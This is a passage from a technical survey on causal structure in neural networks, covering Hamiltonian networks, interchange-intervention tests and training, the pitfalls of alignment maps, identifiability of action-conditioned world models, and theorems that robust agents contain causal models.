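\frac{dq}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}
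$$

These equations keep *H* constant for any weights, because the two contributions to its change cancel:

$$
\frac{dH}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\frac{\partial H}{\partial p} - \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\frac{\partial H}{\partial q} = 0
$$

Hamiltonian neural networks predict motion much better than ordinary ones. They are guaranteed to conserve the learned energy *H*, but not the true energy, so the guarantee doesn't establish the natural explanation that they predict better because they conserve energy. Suppose a weight on a spring has true energy *p*²/2 + *q*²/2, where *p* is momentum and *q* is position, but the network learns *p*²/2 + *q*². If the weight starts at rest at *q* = 1, the learned energy stays at 1, while the true energy along the predicted path rises from 0.5 to 1 by the time the weight reaches *q* = 0.

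In *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2022), Gruver, Finzi and colleagues separated the assumptions that the design combines. One is that energy is conserved. Another is that the equations have a certain geometric property, called symplectic structure. A third is much more modest: velocity is the rate of change of position, so a network has to learn only the acceleration. A network can use this third assumption without the other two:

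$$
\frac{dq}{dt} = v, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = a(q, v)
$$

where *v* is velocity and *a* is an ordinary network. Gruver and colleagues found that the gain came from modelling acceleration directly and from avoiding complications that the choice of coordinates introduces. Energy conservation and symplectic structure were not responsible.

The difference matters as soon as there is friction. With *a* = −*q* − 0.1*v*, the weight on the spring gradually slows down. The looser design can learn this, but the Hamiltonian equations above can't represent it, whatever the network's weights. In the experiments, networks with looser assumptions matched or beat Hamiltonian ones on systems that conserve energy, and did far better on systems that don't.

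## How can one test whether a trained network follows its intended causal model?

Gruver and colleagues had to train new networks to find out which built-in assumption helped the Hamiltonian networks. We can test an already trained network more directly by changing part of its internal state and checking whether the output changes as the intended causal model predicts.

### Swapping a state between two inputs

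Suppose a network correctly adds any three numbers *x*, *y* and *z*. According to the intended causal model, it first computes the subtotal *S* = *x* + *y* and then adds *z*. Correct outputs can't confirm this, because a network that started with *y* + *z* would give the same totals.

In an interchange intervention, we run the network on one input, the base, but replace one internal state with the state it had on another input, the source. The Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with the base [1, 3, 5] and the source [4, 5, 6]. In the causal model, *S* is 4 for the base and 9 for the source. If we replace the 4 with 9 and keep the base's *z* = 5, the causal model outputs 14. A network that follows this model should also output 14 when we make the same swap in the part that is supposed to hold *S*.

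The table shows three networks that always add correctly, each with two hidden units.

| Network | First unit | Second unit | Output | Output after swapping the first unit | Output after swapping the second unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | *x* + *y* | *z* | sum of the units | 14 | 10 |
| B | *x* | *y* + *z* | sum of the units | 12 | 12 |
| C | *x* + *y* + *z* | *x* + *y* − *z* | first unit | 15 | 9 |

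Network A gives 14 when we swap its first unit, which supports the intended model. In Network B, swapping either unit alone does not give 14, and swapping both gives 15, the source's own total. No choice of units in B plays the role of *S*, so B does not follow the intended model. Network C also fails the test, at least when we swap whole units.

A network can pass a single swap by luck. If the source were [4, 3, 6], the causal model would predict 7 + 5 = 12, and swapping B's first unit would also give 4 + 8 = 12. B passes whenever the two inputs have the same *y*.

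Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, proposed using such swaps to test whether a causal model is a causal abstraction of a network, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the network. For a model *H* with one intermediate variable *V*, aligned with a part *P* of the network *N*, the condition is

$$
H_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b) = N_{P \leftarrow P(s)}(b) \quad \text{for every base } b \text{ and source } s
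$$

where *V*(*s*) and *P*(*s*) are the values that the variable and the part take on the source. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two sides match.

Interchange intervention accuracy can be below 100% even when the network gets every ordinary input right. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that should output "true" only if both of its inputs, *p* and *q*, are 1. Its first hidden unit is 0.45*p* + 0.05*q* and stands for *p* in the intended model. Its second is 0.05*p* + 0.5*q* and stands for *q*. The network outputs "true" if the two units add up to more than 1, which gives the right answer for all four possible inputs. But if we take the first unit's value from the input (1, 0) and the second's from (0, 1), the intended model predicts "true", while the network outputs "false"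 because the sum is only 0.95. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail like this, so the accuracy is 81.25%.

### Training on the swaps

The same paper introduced interchange intervention training, which uses the swaps to train a network as well as test it. The designer first decides which units should hold which variable. Training then makes swaps in both the network and the causal model, and the loss compares the two outputs. Each update adjusts the weights that process the base and those that produced the source's state. In the example above, one update raised the interchange intervention accuracy to 100%.

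If the loss is zero, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network for the pairs of inputs that the loss covers. In theory the loss covers every possible pair, but training uses only a sample, and the guarantee doesn't extend to pairs outside it. The converse doesn't hold, because a network can pass every swap while its loss is still above zero, as the example network does after the update.

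Geiger and colleagues tested the method on images of four handwritten digits in a grid. The top-left digit points to one of the other three, and the network must output the digit it points to. Training images never showed certain digits in certain positions, such as a 5 at the bottom left, but test images did. In the intended model, the network identifies each digit separately and then follows the pointer. The researchers aligned each quarter of an early layer with the digit in the corresponding position. Every version in the table got at least 99% of the training images right.

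| Training | Correct on test images | Correct after swaps on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Standard, plus predicting each digit from its quarter | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Standard, plus images with swapped digits | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange, with swaps within and between positions | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Interchange, with swaps within positions only | 0.1% | 16.9% |

The last version passed 99.5% of the swaps on training images, so success on those swaps is little evidence of how a network will handle new inputs. Swaps between positions help because they can place the internal state for a 5 at the bottom left, where the training images never had one. Swapping digits in the images themselves has a similar effect and worked almost as well. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from exposing the network to the missing combinations.

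A language task gives clearer evidence that the internal swaps matter. The researchers trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. Adding recombined sentences to the training data led to perfect answers but very low interchange intervention accuracy. Interchange training brought both answer accuracy and interchange intervention accuracy close to 100% when the researchers aligned the intended variable with the middle or later layers. On a third task, following commands in a grid world, interchange training raised accuracy for unfamiliar combinations involving size from 42% to 66%, but accuracy for unfamiliar directions stayed below 1%.

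Researchers have since used the method for other purposes. *CAuSE* (2025) trains a model to explain a classifier's decisions in words, using swaps to make the model's internal steps mirror the classifier's. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) requires its learner to discover regularities from the effects of interventions, without a causal model supplied by the researcher.

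### What wiring leaves open

Unlike a mask, interchange training constrains what the parts of a network contain. But this constraint depends on how well training succeeds, whereas the missing-path guarantee does not. Sometimes a mask makes the swap test unnecessary. If the first part of an adding network receives only *x* and *y*, and the second receives only *z*, then swapping the first part in our example is the same as running the network on [4, 5, 5], so a network that adds correctly must output 14.

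When several parts of a network receive the same input, correct wiring and correct outputs are not enough to show that the network follows its intended causal model. The car software that reports "red light" whenever it detects a pedestrian or a red light has the intended bottleneck and always stops when it should. We can expose the mistake with a swap, using an empty road with no red light as the base and a scene with a pedestrian but no red light as the source. If we copy only the value of the "red light" unit from the source into the base, the intended model predicts that the car will go, but the car stops.

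Making this prediction requires knowing that the source image contains no red light. Interchange training needs this kind of information for every source it uses, so someone still has to label the concepts. In the digit experiment, the causal model looked up the correct label of each digit.

The test also does not check how a part encodes its variable. In the hall lamp example, two units that both output "up" when their switches are down pass every swap. This is harmless if the aim is to find which variable each unit tracks, but a user who takes the units' names literally will misread them.

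Esponera and Cinà (2025), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, trained a network wired to match a causal graph, with and without interchange training. The network predicts blood glucose after a meal in people with type 1 diabetes. It has 13 modules, one for each variable in an established simulator, connected as in the simulator's causal graph. On 30 simulated patients, interchange training lowered the mean squared error by 96 (mg/dL)² one hour after the meal and by 128 after two hours. The results with and without it overlapped, and the researchers did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

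The swap loss fell but never reached zero. It has a separate term for each module, so the researchers could see that the modules for glucose in the blood and tissues matched the simulator least well. They also trained a network of 13 unconnected modules, which predicted nearly the same value for everyone, with or without interchange training. This suggests that the method works better when the connections between modules suit the causal model.

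The researchers simplified the causal model in the main experiment by removing two feedback loops from the simulator. Interchange training can't correct such a change. Esponera and Cinà point out that if the causal model is wrong, the method will align the network with the wrong model.

### When any translation is allowed

Ordinary training rarely gives each variable its own units. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a network that judges whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Researchers found no set of units in it that behaved like the intended variables, but they did find a match after rotating the axes of a hidden layer.

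Similarly, in network C, the third adding network, half the sum of the units is *x* + *y*, and half their difference is *z*. On the base input, these are 4 and 5. We can replace the 4 with 9, translate back to unit values of 14 and 4, and read off an output of 14. With this translation, called an alignment map, C passes the test for every pair of inputs.

Network C is just network A with its axes rotated and stretched. A critic could still object that C's first unit already holds the finished total and that deleting the second would change nothing. Whether C follows the intended model depends on whether a mixture of units counts as a part of the network.

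Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test becomes empty if the map can be any reversible function. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network that meets five conditions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are;
- different inputs produce different states in every layer;
- every layer has some state that leads to each possible output;
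- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order;
- the network performs the task correctly.

Under these conditions, each state identifies the input that produced it. A sufficiently complex map can therefore carry out the algorithm's computation itself, by computing the algorithm's variables from the state and converting their values after a swap into a state that gives the required output. This cannot happen with Network B, because it fails the second condition. The inputs [1, 3, 5] and [1, 4, 4] have different subtotals, 4 and 5, but both produce the hidden values 1 and 8, so no map can recover *S* from those values.

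The theorem establishes only that such a map exists, but the researchers also trained some successfully. In one task, Pythia language models of four sizes had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Non-linear maps matched an algorithm for this task to untrained models of every size with perfect accuracy, even though untrained models can't do the task. With linear maps, the match improved during training roughly in step with the model's performance on the task.

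One response is to allow only linear maps or rotations. The theorem then no longer applies, but the test assumes that networks encode variables linearly and can miss any that they don't. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable with a non-linear code in a pretrained large language model, although other researchers had found non-linear codes in small networks. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) trains non-linear maps, using swaps between prompts with a certain feature and prompts without it. Anyone who uses such maps needs other evidence that the map itself isn't producing the result.

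Even linear maps can mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) studied how the language model Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers. In the proposed algorithm, an internal variable records whether to carry a one. If we take 27 + 64, which needs a carry, and replace this variable with its value for 18 + 11, which doesn't, the answer should change from 91 to 81. Rotations could not produce this effect reliably, but a slightly more flexible linear map could.

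The researchers then deleted the two dimensions that the map used. The model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model apparently hardly relies on them, although other parts may have compensated. According to Sutter and colleagues, the map had linked two unrelated directions in the model's internal states. The value along one differs between sums with and without a carry, and changing the value along the other raises or lowers the answer by ten. They also found that maps could use the carry signal to change answers by amounts other than ten, which no sensible method of addition would do.

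These objections mostly concern maps that researchers fit after training. One advantage of building the structure in is that the designer decides in advance which units will hold which variable, so there is no map to fit.

### Rivals that pass the same tests

More than one causal model can pass every swap on the same network. Suppose an adding network keeps *x*, *y* and *z* in three separate units and adds them in one step. If we swap the first two units together, the output is 14, as the model that starts with *x* + *y* predicts. If we swap the last two, the output is 1 + 5 + 6 = 12, as the model that starts with *y* + *z* predicts. Both models pass for all inputs, although the network computes neither subtotal. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports the same problem in experiments. Several algorithms reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy on one network, and a single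 algorithm could match several parts of the network equally well.

In other cases, an intervention that nobody has tried could distinguish the rival models. The top-left part of the digit network might hold the pointer digit itself, or only the position it points to. Swaps between pointers can't distinguish these possibilities. But if we copy the pointer's state to another position, the network can output the right digit only if that state identifies the digit.

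*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, September 2026) describes a procedure for finding such interventions. It starts with all the candidate models that fit the existing data. It finds an intervention for which at least two of them predict different results, normally the lowest-cost one, tries it on the real system and discards the candidates that predicted the wrong result. It stops when the remaining candidates, of which there may be several, make the same predictions for every permitted intervention up to a chosen cost. If the true model was among the original candidates, those predictions must be correct, even for interventions nobody has tried.

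The researchers tested this on networks given images of three coloured digits. As before, one digit is a pointer, and the network must determine whether the digit the pointer selects is large, meaning at least 5. In the observed images, large digits were nearly red and small ones nearly green, so a network could rely on either shape or colour. Ordinary networks trained on up to 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited single digits to break the link between shape and colour, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based answer 26% of the time, because the networks had learned to rely on colour.

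The researchers audited 18 networks that had a separate module for each digit. On average, the procedure needed 13.6 edits per image to certify a network's behaviour up to half the full range from green to red. The researchers gave an edit more weight the further it moved a digit's colour from the original. By that measure, random testing with the same stopping rule needed about eight times as much editing. They checked every certificate against all the permitted interventions. In the 1,728 runs where the true model was among the candidates, every certificate was correct to within 0.05 in the network's output probability.

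Three of the networks had a hidden bypass, a separate encoder that read the pointer. Setting the named pointer unit therefore had no effect on the output, but every candidate included such an effect. The certificates were still correct when the permitted interventions only changed the images. When they also included setting the pointer unit, up to twice the earlier cost limit, 97% of runs ended with an invalid certificate. The procedure missed the error because it tests only interventions on which the candidates disagree, and they all agreed about this unit. Twenty additional random interventions exposed 69% of the invalid certificates.

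### The evidence to report

Joshi and colleagues recommend stating exactly what quantity a claim is about, which interventions support it and which alternatives the evidence leaves open. For the digit network, the quantity is the share of swaps at one layer that change the output as the intended model predicts. It was 94.9% on test images. As in the refusal example, other parts of the network might do the same job, and ruling that out requires a search for alternatives. Researchers can test whether the network needs that layer's states by deleting them. Accuracy for each variable is also useful, since the average can be high even when one variable doesn't match.

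The result depends on how researchers choose the inputs and swaps. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) explains that a network responds deterministically to a given input and intervention, so the only randomness comes from sampling the inputs and interventions. A report should therefore describe how researchers sampled them and which units they changed. If the data determine only whole blocks of units, the theorem by Zaghw and colleagues is a reason to swap whole blocks.

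Researchers should also name the rival models they tested and those they could not rule out. If they fitted an alignment map, they should repeat the fit on an untrained network. A similar score would suggest that the map, rather than anything the network learned, produces the result. In the same way, a random-structure control can show that real pathways are unnecessary for accuracy.

Finally, testers should hold some interventions out of both training and the search for a map, and these should differ from the training interventions in ways that matter for the claim. In the sentence-completion experiment, the non-linear maps worked on new sentences with names from training but failed on sentences with new names. The test also needs enough interventions. By Khanzadeh and colleagues' formula, about 30 random interventions give a 95% chance of exposing a causal model that is wrong on one in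 ten interventions. If the model is wrong on only one in a thousand, the same chance requires about 3,000.

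## Do structured world models recover how the world responds to actions?

For a world model, the interventions that matter most are the actions of the agent that uses it. A robot deciding whether to push a block or go around it has to compare the outcomes of both actions, though it will take only one.

People use the term "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, describes the usual design for agents. An encoder turns what the agent has seen and done into a hidden state *z*. A transition network predicts the next hidden state from *z* and an action *a*. Then either a planner tries out sequences of actions in the model and picks the most promising one, or a policy (a rule for choosing actions) learns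 from simulated runs.

This design assumes that the past affects the future only through the current state and action. The separate action input lets the action affect the forecast, but training may leave that input unused or give it the wrong weight.

### What training for reward leaves out

Some world models learn only to predict reward and value, where value is the total reward an agent can expect from a state onwards. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gives the theory behind them. Let *v* be a function that gives each state a score. The Bellman update of a state *s* under a policy *π* is

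$$
(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\,\right]
$$

where *a* is the action that *π* picks, *r* the immediate reward, *s′* the next state, and *γ* a factor that makes later rewards count for less. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and functions if they give the same updates for all of them.

Value-equivalent models can make different predictions about what will happen. Suppose pressing a button leads to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, with equal probability. A model that predicts a third state, worth 5, gives the same average value and so the same update. But if a new task makes the third state worthless and leaves the other two unchanged, the true average is still 5, while the model's average is 0. Requiring a match for more value functions rules out more models, and a model that matches for every value function must have the right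 probabilities.

The hidden state can also drop whatever does not affect value. If a robot earns reward for reaching a door, and one of its actions also switches on a lamp, a value-equivalent model need not represent the lamp. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) treats this as an advantage, because the model doesn't use capacity on irrelevant details. But a model that omits the lamp can't be used to predict this side effect of the robot's action.

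Grimm counts MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, among the successes of this approach. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that MuZero's model evaluates unseen policies poorly, which limits how much planning can improve on the current policy. Planning still helps because the search favours actions to which the policy already gives high probability, and the model is more accurate for those actions.

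Training a model to predict everything the camera sees has the opposite weakness. A warning light a few pixels wide hardly affects a video forecast's error but may determine what the driver should do. Kim therefore argues that researchers should evaluate prediction and planning separately.

### When the data never vary the action

Even a model that learns to predict the whole state can get the effects of actions wrong. Let the state and action be single numbers, and let the true average of the next state be

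$$
z' = 0.5z + 0.3a
$$

Suppose that the data come from a policy that always sets *a* = *z*. Then the next state is 0.8*z* on average, and three formulas fit equally well:

| Formula | Forecast for *z* = 1, *a* = 1 | Forecast for *z* = 1, *a* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8*z* | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.5*z* + 0.3*a* (true) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.8*a* | 0.8 | 0 |

Any other formula whose two weights add up to 0.8 fits the data equally well. More data from the same policy would not distinguish these formulas, because *a* always equals *z* in that data. A mask that blocked the action would force the first formula, and a mask that blocked the state would force the third, both without losing accuracy.

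Recordings of experts can come close to this situation, since a skilled driver acts much the same way whenever the road looks the same. But a planner needs forecasts for actions the driver did not take.

### Conditions for recovering the state and its response

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, prove when a model can recover both the hidden state and its response to actions from recordings such as images. They assume that the recordings reveal the full state and that the state follows

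$$
z_{t+1} = A z_t + B a_t + \xi_t
$$

where *A* and *B* are matrices and the noise *ξ* is independent of the state and the action. States and actions are jointly Gaussian, and the state's distribution stays the same over time, with independent components of variance 1. The encoder's outputs must have this distribution too, and training minimises the error in predicting the next output.

The condition on the state concerns *R*, the covariance matrix of the predictable part, *Az* + *Ba*. Its smallest eigenvalue must exceed the square of its largest:

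$$
\gamma_{\text{rep}} = \lambda_{\min}(R) - \lambda_{\max}(R)^2 > 0
$$

The condition on the actions is that they vary in every direction among cases with the same state:

$$
\rho_{\text{tr}} = \lambda_{\min}\big(\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Cov}(a \mid z)]\big) > 0
$$

If both conditions hold, every model that minimises the training error recovers the state up to a rotation or reflection and predicts the correct average response in those coordinates. This holds for every combination of state and action, however rare in the data.

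The eigenvalues of *R* are the shares of variance that the model can predict. If one hidden variable is 80% predictable and another is 50% predictable, the state condition fails, because 0.5 is less than 0.8² = 0.64. A curved function of the first variable can be 64% predictable, so the proof does not rule out an encoder that records this function instead of the second variable. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in simulations the errors changed smoothly across the boundary. With a single hidden variable, the condition always holds if there is some noise and the state is at least partly predictable, because a share between 0 and 1 is larger than its square. The one-variable example therefore fails only because the action never varies for a given state.

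Zhang and colleagues also bound the errors of an imperfectly trained model. Let $\Delta_{\text{enc}}$ be the extra prediction error due to the encoder, and $\Delta_{\text{pred}}$ the error that the transition network adds. If $\Delta_{\text{enc}}$ is small enough relative to $\gamma_{\text{rep}}$, the mean squared error of the learned transition on data from the same policy is at most

$$
C\,\Delta_{\text{pred}} + C\,(1 + \lVert A \rVert^2)\,\frac{\Delta_{\text{enc}}}{\gamma_{\text{rep}}}
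$$

for some constant *C*. The closer the state condition is to failing, the more an encoder's errors can matter.

For other actions, the errors can be much larger. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any extra error *δ* on the training data, some predictor has an error of *δ*/$\rho_{\text{tr}}$ when the actions vary freely around their usual values. In the one-variable example, suppose that the policy adds a little randomness:

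$$
a = \sqrt{1-\sigma^2}\,z + \sigma\eta, \qquad \sigma = 0.1
$$

where *η* is random with variance 1. Now $\rho_{\text{tr}}$ is σ² = 0.01, so perfect training on unlimited data would find the true formula. But a model that ignores the action and forecasts about 0.8*z* has an extra squared error of only 0.3² × 0.01 = 0.0009, which is easy to miss beside a noise variance of 0.36. If the actions instead varied around their usual values with variance 1, the extra error would be 0.09, a hundred times as large. The theorem shows that errors can grow this much, but does not set an upper limit.

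The researchers simulated systems that meet their assumptions, with four nonlinear ways of turning states into recordings. At *σ* = 0, the models' predictions were accurate for the policy's own actions but inaccurate for others. As *σ* grew, these errors shrank, and a planner using the models ended up closer to its goals. The guarantees do not yet cover nonlinear dynamics, partly hidden states or limited data.

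Variation in the actions is not enough if it has the wrong source. By assuming that the noise is independent of the action, Zhang and colleagues exclude hidden common causes, as Kori and Russo do when they treat an action input as a do(). Suppose a driver reacts to something the camera misses, *u*, so that *a* = *z* + *u*, and *u* also adds 0.4*u* to the next state. Since *u* = *a* − *z*, the next state is

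$$
0.5z + 0.3a + 0.4(a - z) = 0.1z + 0.7a
$$

The action now varies for a given state, and only one formula fits the data, but that formula gives the action more than twice its true effect. This error cannot occur if the variation comes from a random number generator.

### One arm, two ways of collecting data

The state condition builds on an earlier result about LeJEPA, a method that trains an encoder to give similar outputs for related recordings, such as nearby frames of a video. LeJEPA also pushes the outputs towards a standard Gaussian distribution, so the encoder can't succeed by giving every image the same output. It doesn't reconstruct pixels, and its basic form has no action input.

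Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that the best possible encoder recovers the hidden variables up to a rotation or reflection if those variables are independent, Gaussian and equally persistent. If each variable has a correlation of 0.9 between two frames, a linear function of the variables has a correlation of at most 0.9, a purely quadratic one at most 0.81 and a purely cubic one at most 0.73. Any nonlinearity in the encoder therefore makes its outputs for the two frames less alike. They also prove that, among worlds with independent variables, unchanging statistics and additive noise, only Gaussian ones have this guarantee.

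They tested this on images of a simulated two-joint arm. In one condition, they sampled the joint angles from a Gaussian distribution. In the other, the angles came from 10,000 episodes of a policy moving the arm towards goals. The table shows *R*² for linear fits in both directions.

| Data | Encoder's outputs, predicted from the angles | Angles, predicted from the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian sampling, high correlation between frames | 0.95 | 0.95 |
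| Goal-directed, best of seven gaps between frames | 0.50 | 0.80 and 0.78 |

The arm and its rendering were the same, so the difference must come from how the researchers collected the data. The encoder trained on goal-directed movement kept much of the information about the joint angles, but a linear function of the angles explained only half of the variation in its outputs. Goal-directed movement broke several assumptions at once. The angles were not Gaussian, one joint's position persisted longer than the other's, and the joints had limits. We can't tell which of these caused the difference.

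The better encoder also produced better plans. To plan a path, the researchers drew a straight line from a starting position to a goal in each encoder's space and found the images closest to it. Over 30 pairs of positions, the Gaussian encoder's paths were statistically indistinguishable from paths planned with the true angles, while the goal-directed encoder's paths were longer. This tests the map of states, but a real controller would still have to learn which actions move the arm along the path.

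Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting training data by exploration that resembles a random walk. The same advice follows from the condition on actions. An efficient agent visits few states and does nearly the same thing each time it returns to one, so its records are poor training data for both halves of a world model.

### Structured models on new interventions

Designers might hope that the right structure would make up for such data. One common structure gives each object in a scene its own part of the hidden state. Another puts a causal graph over the hidden variables. Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026) do this in *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, with a plug-in that sits between the encoder and the transition network and passes the hidden state through a learned graph without cycles. They added it to eight world models, four with a single undivided state and four with separate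 parts for objects.

To test the models, they changed a variable in a simulator, such as the position of one of three orbiting bodies, and let the simulator compute what came next. Each model then had to pick the correct outcome from a set of candidates. Averaging the published scores within each group of four models gives these percentages of correct first choices:

| Simulation | Undivided state | With plug-in | Object-based | With plug-in |
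|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-body physics | 9.9 | 21.6 | 14.9 | 25.8 |
| Chemistry | 29.9 | 30.0 | 20.2 | 26.6 |
| 2D shapes | 46.4 | 46.3 | 44.2 | 50.0 |
| 3D cubes | 29.8 | 30.7 | 21.8 | 23.0 |

Without the plug-in, the object-based models beat the undivided ones only on the physics task. The plug-in raised the score in 21 of the 32 combinations of model and simulation and lowered it in 10. Its gains on the physics task were large, but it sometimes made ordinary forecasts worse. In chemistry, one model's accuracy in forecasting ten steps ahead fell from 78% to 25%.

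The causal graph probably doesn't explain most of the gains. The plug-in has its own three-stage training schedule and can learn from the simulator's true states, which the original models don't receive. On the physics task, one object-based model scored 11.5% in its original form, 27.7% with the new training but no causal layer, and 31.0% with both, so more than four-fifths of the gain came without the graph. In the main comparison, the same model scored only 15.0% with the plug-in, so the result also seems to depend heavily on the training settings. Ding and colleagues prove that their method recovers the true graph, but the proof assumes that the labelled states fix the meaning of every hidden coordinate.

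*InfluenceField* (Yang, Wang and Huang, 2026) used more thorough controls. It added a layer to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images and video. The layer divides each picture into a 14 × 14 grid and learns how strongly each location influences every other. To predict what would happen without a particular domino, the layer overwrites the values at the domino's location and lets the effects spread through the grid.

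Yang and colleagues prove that ordinary recordings cannot determine the arrows in such a layer, because the recordings allow the same kind of mixing as the exam marks did. The arrows become identifiable if training also includes the outcome of an intervention at every location, provided that, among other conditions, the model is given each intervention's target and different edited states lead to different next states. In practice, simulators carried out the interventions. In a test on a simulated linear system of 64 locations, recovery of the arrows was near chance without interventions and nearly exact when they covered every location.

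They then compared several versions of the full model on 793 questions about the causes and effects of events in videos:

| Version | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 54.3% |
| With an ordinary block of the same size | 59.1% |
| With the new layer, but no causal training | 61.4% |
| With causal training, but interventions paired with the wrong outcomes | 64.0% |
| Full version | 67.4% |
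| Full version, with the learned arrows reversed during the test | 59.3% |

Of the 13.1-point gain, 4.8 points came from extra capacity, 2.3 from the layer's structure and 6.0 from the causal training. That training uses both interventions and pairs of videos that show the same scene with different colours or backgrounds. Pairing interventions with the wrong outcomes lowered accuracy on counterfactual questions from 61.0% to 56.3%, slightly below the accuracy without intervention training. The model therefore learned from the outcomes of the interventions.

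Reversing the arrows the model had learned lowered its accuracy by 11.1 points on planning questions but by only 1.8 points on descriptive ones. This is evidence that the model uses the arrows' directions, but it doesn't show that those directions are correct, because the model would also use wrong ones.

On 176 questions about new combinations of intervention and target, the full version got 59.6% right and the original model got 44.0%. Both did worse than on the full set of questions. The full version did worse on new interventions than on new scenes, new combinations of objects and actions, or new wordings.

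### Capable agents contain models whatever their wiring

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment, whether or not anyone built one in.

The proof infers the model from the agent's choices. Imagine a forecaster who wins a point for correctly saying whether a pavement is wet. We announce that someone will run the sprinkler with probability *q*, and otherwise will dry the pavement. If the sprinkler wets the pavement 80% of the time, the forecaster should say "wet" when 0.8*q* is more than 0.5, which means *q* is above 0.625. An observer who sees the forecaster switch at that point can calculate 0.5/0.625 = 0.8, the probability of a wet pavement under do(sprinkler on). Similar bets with the sprinkler off show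 whether the sprinkler makes any difference.

An imperfect forecaster still reveals the probability approximately. One who loses at most 0.04 points on average could switch anywhere between 0.60 and 0.65, which implies a probability between 0.77 and 0.83. In general, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the loss, as long as the loss is small. The LessWrong post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition for larger graphs. An agent that controls its score despite disturbances must know how the score's direct causes affect it, how those causes are affected by their own causes, and so on upstream.

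The theorem applies to almost all decision problems that meet its assumptions, but those assumptions are demanding. The agent must cope with changes to every variable in the environment, including ones it can't observe, and with random mixtures of changes. It knows which change has occurred, but this makes its task easier and so strengthens the conclusion. Most importantly for world models, its decision must not affect the environment variables that determine the score. This is true of the forecaster, whose bet doesn't affect whether the pavement is wet, but not of a robot that moves a block by pushing it. Richens and Everitt made this assumption mainly to simplify the proofs, and they expect that they could drop it.

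A follow-up covers agents whose actions do change the environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that pursue many different goals in one environment, each with up to *n* sub-goals in sequence. The agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible. An observer can then estimate the probability *P* that an action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

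$$
\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}
$$

The method again uses choices between two incompatible goals. For example, we could ask a robot to push a stuck door 50 times and let it choose between two targets, "at most *k* openings" and "more than *k*". If each push works with probability 0.3, a competent robot switches from "more than *k*" to "at most *k*" when *k* reaches 15, so we can estimate the probability as 15/50, or 0.3.

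For *P* = 0.5 and *n* = 51, the error bound is 0.10 for a perfect agent and 0.14 for one that succeeds half as often as it could. Rare events are harder to recover. For *P* = 0.01 and the same *n*, the error can reach 0.02 even for a perfect agent, which is twice the probability itself. An agent that optimizes only for the next state doesn't reveal these probabilities, because it can choose the best action without knowing how likely that action is to work.

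The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state, the environment has finitely many states and fixed probabilities, and every state is reachable from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem. Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's bound didn't apply, but the average error still fell as the agents mastered longer goals.

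These theorems show that an agent contains a model only in the weak sense that an observer can calculate one from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove any part of the network represents the model or that the agent plans with it. Showing that the network represents it would require other evidence, such as interchange interventions. The recovered model gives the probability of each next state after each action, but it almost never shows whether one variable affects another within the same time step. An agent can therefore reach every goal in one environment without the causal knowledge it would need to adapt to a changed one.

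The theorems also don't conflict with the causal hierarchy, because they start from an agent that already chooses well under interventions or across many goals. They don't explain how training could produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt note that an agent cannot learn a causal model, and so cannot generalise, if its training data leave that model undetermined. If every record has *a* = *z*, then 0.8*z* and 0.8*a* fit the data as well as the true formula does. An agent trained on these records could reach goals that call for a different action only by luck or with a further assumption. A designer who knows that the action's weight is 0.3 could build that in, and the data would then determine the state's weight as 0.5. If the designer built in a wrong weight of 0.6, the model would learn 0.2 for the state and fit the data just as well.

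## Do structured reward models separate what should count from what should not?

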